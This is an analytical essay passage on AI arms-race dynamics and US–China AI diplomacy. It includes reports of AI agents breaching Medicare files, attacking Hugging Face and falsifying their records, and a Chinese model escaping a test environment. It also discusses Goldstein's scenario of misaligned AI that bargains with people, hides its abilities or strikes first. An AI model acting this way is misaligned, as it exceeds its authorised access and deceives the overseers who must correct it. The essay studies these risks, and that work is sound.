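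Some safety work should help a developer compete, contrary to the assumption that precautions only slow a team down. In *ai arms race*, a page of posts from the forum LessWrong, a commenter argues that developers will have to make AI safe in at least some respects for it to work in the real world. For example, an agent that attacks other companies while doing its job is a bad product.

If each precaution slowed the teams half as much, the two hostile teams in the first example would both choose complete safety if neither knew its own or the other's capability. If both capabilities were known, the chance of disaster would fall from 67% to 42%. Safety methods that slow development less might therefore reduce the risk as much as an agreement between rivals, without requiring either to trust the other.

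The model also assumes that the first team to finish gets everything that matters. If the second team could still do well, it would mind losing less, and *e* would be lower. President Trump's view is closer to the model's worst case. He told reporters on 20 November that "whoever wins SI wins", where SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). The model doesn't cover teams so hostile that they would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

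In the model, teams know exactly how much danger each cut in safety creates. Real developers don't have this knowledge, and one that underestimates the danger will cut too much even without a rival. The model also has only one race, so teams can't learn from a small disaster before a large one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that the model leaves out uncertain information, differences in hostility between teams and how a real race would develop over time.

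It still seems right that rivalry can lead people to take risks they understand. Uber's engineers knew that brakes prevent crashes, but they switched off their car's emergency brake partly because they feared looking bad next to competitors.

### When an accident looks like an attack

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent reached non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received a report of the breach only in September. The news broke on the second day of Chinese President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, according to *US v China* (2026), an opinion article by Cory Alpert in The Straits Times. Alpert writes that the incident was the first to raise the prospect of AI systems taking hostile actions without a political decision behind them. OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face in July, before the Australian breach became public, but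 Hugging Face is a company.

Australia is an American ally, so it had little reason to suspect that Washington had ordered the breach. If the agent had reached files in a Chinese ministry instead, China would have had much more reason to suspect Washington. Its investigators would have found a persistent intruder operating from the computers of a leading American AI company.

An accidental breach would have seemed to confirm a warning that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, had already given. On 13 September he wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’* adds that he also warned of foreign agencies using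 AI for "large-scale espionage".

American officials might misread a Chinese accident in the same way. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that any AI-based attack comes from foreign models, which he described as predominantly Chinese, although OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face. A Chinese accident is quite possible. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

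An apology would do little to reduce suspicion, because a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 20% chance that an American intrusion was deliberate. If an innocent government would always call it an accident and a guilty one would do so 95% of the time, the apology lowers their estimate only to about 19%. Suppose the United States instead hands over convincing, detailed records of what the agent did. If an innocent government could produce such records 90% of the time and a guilty one could fake them only 10% of the time, the estimate falls to about 3%.

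Such records may be hard to provide. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their records, and genuine records could reveal secrets about how the model works. The accused government may also not know what happened. OpenAI didn't link its agents to the attack until a week after it ended. If a foreign government had asked during that week, American officials could have sincerely denied that an American system was responsible, and their next denial would have been harder to believe once the truth came out.

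More accidents would also give governments better cover for deliberate attacks. A state could test a rival's defences and blame a runaway AI agent. A rival that expected this might distrust the explanation even when it was true.

It is much less clear how likely any of this is to cause a war. Governments have broken into each other's computers for decades without fighting over it, and stolen health records would be an unlikely reason to start. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, told VOA in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could trigger or escalate a war.

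The danger would be greater if an agent entered the systems that control nuclear weapons, especially during a crisis over Taiwan. A government already looking for signs of a first strike might not be able to wait a week for an explanation. The agent could cause this danger without understanding what it had found. In July, many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face without a clear idea of how it would help them.

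### Bargaining with a misaligned AI

A misaligned AI could also become a party to a conflict. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's theory of bargaining to AI systems that have goals that conflict with human goals, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as people. He leaves out much weaker systems, which would pose little threat, and much stronger ones, which would have no need to bargain.

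Such systems wouldn't need a government of their own. Goldstein suggests they might start with something like a strike at a company that uses AI workers, then pool money and protect one another. They could also fight as guerrillas or in a civil war, which is how most wars now happen. The agents that attacked Hugging Face showed that AI systems can divide up work and make rules without anyone telling them to, though they were trying to fool a scorer, not fight people.

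Goldstein expects AI systems and people to disagree about who would win a war between them, because benchmarks don't measure the chance of victory, nobody has fought such a war before, and the two sides may analyse the same evidence very differently. People who think of AI as an obedient tool may also be certain they would win, and so see no reason to bargain.

Even if people and AI agreed about their relative strength today, AI would probably keep improving. People would then be like Fearon's declining state, with a reason to act while they still could, and an AI that expected this would have a reason to strike first or hide its abilities. Some compromises would make the problem worse because they would themselves shift the balance of power, as when an AI is weakened by accepting an off-switch or strengthened by gaining a limited right to improve itself. Stalin's demand for Finnish islands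 raised a similar problem, since handing them over would have changed the balance of power.

Goldstein also worries that a war, once started, would be hard to limit. States sometimes keep wars limited without an agreement because both sides recognise the same obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the difference between soldiers and civilians. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They usually work because each side has something similar to lose. But an AI may have no cities or civilians of its own, and its data centres may be inside human cities.

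In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both keep the war limited and 0.1 if both fight a total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. Two states with similar cities to protect might be that confident, but people and an AI have no obvious reason to be.

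Some of his remedies seem to work against each other. Letting AI systems own property and trade would make peace more valuable to them, but it would also give them resources to fight with. Designing them to think more like people could help humans and AI systems agree about each side's chances of winning a conflict, while a wide range of designs would make it harder for AI systems to organise. He also suggests giving them a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, so that both sides have a border to respect.

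He also wants limits on how fast AI improves and on its use to improve itself. Rivalry between states makes such limits especially difficult, because a government that held back its own AI to avoid a conflict with that AI might lose ground to a rival that didn't.

The argument assumes that AI systems will have goals that conflict with ours and will be able to act together on them. Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence apply to the first assumption. If both assumptions are correct, Goldstein's analysis, unlike most takeover scenarios, gives a reason to worry about AI that is no smarter than people.

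### Slowing down together

A mutual slowdown is the most direct way to reduce the pressure to cut corners. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for less in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace across the industry and cooperating internationally.

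If the two hostile teams in the race model agreed to be completely safe, each team's expected payoff would rise from 0.25 to 0.5. But a team that secretly cut its safety to about 0.82 would win two-thirds of the time and have an expected payoff of about 0.54. If catching a cheat restarted the race and returned both teams' expected payoffs to 0.25, cheating would stop being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught was above about 15%. If µ were 0.5, so that cutting corners mattered more, the threshold would be about 30%.

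Inspectors might therefore not have to be perfect, but they would have to catch a cheater before it won the race. Safety is hard to inspect from outside. Satellites, for example, can't show how carefully a company tested a model. An agreement limiting chips or electricity would be easier to check, but it would do less to stop a team from using its permitted chips recklessly.

A slowdown that both sides can verify would also help prevent war, because if a rival grows stronger in small steps, the two sides have time to adjust their bargain after each one. A slowdown by only one side could make war more likely by letting the other overtake it. Many in China suspect that American advocates of a slowdown want China alone to slow down, and a Bloomberg opinion column in Mint says that Beijing sees such calls as an attempt to hold China back.

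They have some reason for suspicion. Amodei has argued that democracies should keep their technological lead over China, and he supports limits on advanced chip exports that would slow China enough to widen that lead. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" could make cooperation on AI regulation harder. The Communist Party newspaper Global Times called his proposal an "unrealistic delusion".

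### Using a lead to buy time

The argument for a lead is that a developer far ahead of its rivals can be careful without being overtaken. The race model supports this when everyone knows who is ahead, because the leader then takes precautions in proportion to its lead. But how careful the leader is also depends on how much the second team minds losing.

Suppose the United States has a lead of 0.2 over China and *e* is 0.5, which gives the United States a safety level of 0.4. If restrictions on chips raise the lead to 0.3 but also raise *e* to 0.9, the safety level falls to about 0.33. The race becomes more dangerous despite the larger lead, because China is more willing to take risks.

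Some Chinese statements suggest that this is a real concern. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to ChinaTechNews' *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post. Gao doesn't speak for the government. Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of Huawei, has suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up to reach the level where they can "also feel the risks".

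The lead may also be smaller than it looks. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in building its own chips, but according to the Bloomberg column, its AI systems may be only months behind. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, told a panel that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up. The lead is therefore unlikely to make China give up the race.

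A lead in AI improves safety only if the leader uses it to slow down and work on safety, which a government cannot do if it must stay ahead at all times. The US government talks mainly about keeping its lead. Bessent told CNBC that "we must stay ahead", arguing that American laboratories at the frontier are the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump has said he is open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

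A large lead also makes war more likely if the rival expects the leader to exploit it. Advocates of a lead therefore need an answer to Fearon's problem of promises that nobody can enforce.

### What to share and what to keep secret

Secrecy protects powerful AI systems from theft, and in the race model an accident is less likely when competitors don't know anyone's capability. But secrecy can also lead governments to misjudge one another's strength, and it hides accidents that others could learn from. The Medicare breach stayed secret for months, and during that time nobody outside Australia or the United States could have used it to prepare for something similar.

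The best compromise may be for governments to share information about accidents and safety methods while keeping their models secret. The two are hard to separate, because a rival that reads a report of an agent breaking into a well-defended network also learns how good the agent is at hacking. A government might therefore delay the reports its rival most needs.

A more open model has helped investigators at least once. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, to analyse the July attack after more restricted American models proved less useful. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, which is convenient for defenders but also lets attackers use it with little oversight.

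The Bloomberg column argues that companies and researchers should exchange information directly, because regulators may struggle to keep up with the technical details. It cites Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who thinks China has made more progress on AI that improves itself than many in the West realise, partly because Chinese researchers describe it in different terms. Researchers who read each other's work would be more likely than diplomats to notice this.

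### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese governments first held formal talks about AI in May 2024, in Switzerland. That November, Xi and President Joe Biden agreed on one narrow point, that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in writing. Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* reports that the White House announced the agreement and the Chinese government's summary repeated it.

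At their meeting in Washington in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to continue talks, which the American side calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was still reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

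The governments would have to decide which incidents to report. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a report would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the channel to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A breach like the Medicare one would clearly meet Triolo's standard if it happened in China, but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo added that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, because it can't warn the other about incidents it doesn't know about.

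In remarks released on 11 November, Bessent gave no start date for the channel and no details of how it would handle alerts, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, but the main AI results American officials announced afterwards concerned guardrails and military decisions.

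At the summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. But back at the White House on 20 November, he announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails", adding that the technology "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

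Bessent told CNBC the same day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions" made by AI. He also said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", a much weaker rule because it could leave many smaller decisions to machines. VOA found that no written statement from the talks included the agreement.

China's account was vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua said Xi had told Trump the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure it "remains under human control". Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news article, notes that the Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems. It also asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole. TechRadar's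 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

There is some common ground. A Chinese safety framework from 2024 said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. Its third version, in September 2026, warned of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI. China's deputy ambassador to the United Nations, Sun Lei, has urged caution with military AI to avoid miscalculation and an arms race. McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow, though he says talks could still build some confidence.

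A crisis line is useful only if the other side answers, and Beijing declined the call when the Pentagon tried to use one during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon. The agreement to keep people involved in military decisions doesn't cover accidents by private companies. It would not have stopped the agent that reached the Medicare files, because that agent wasn't carrying out a military operation.
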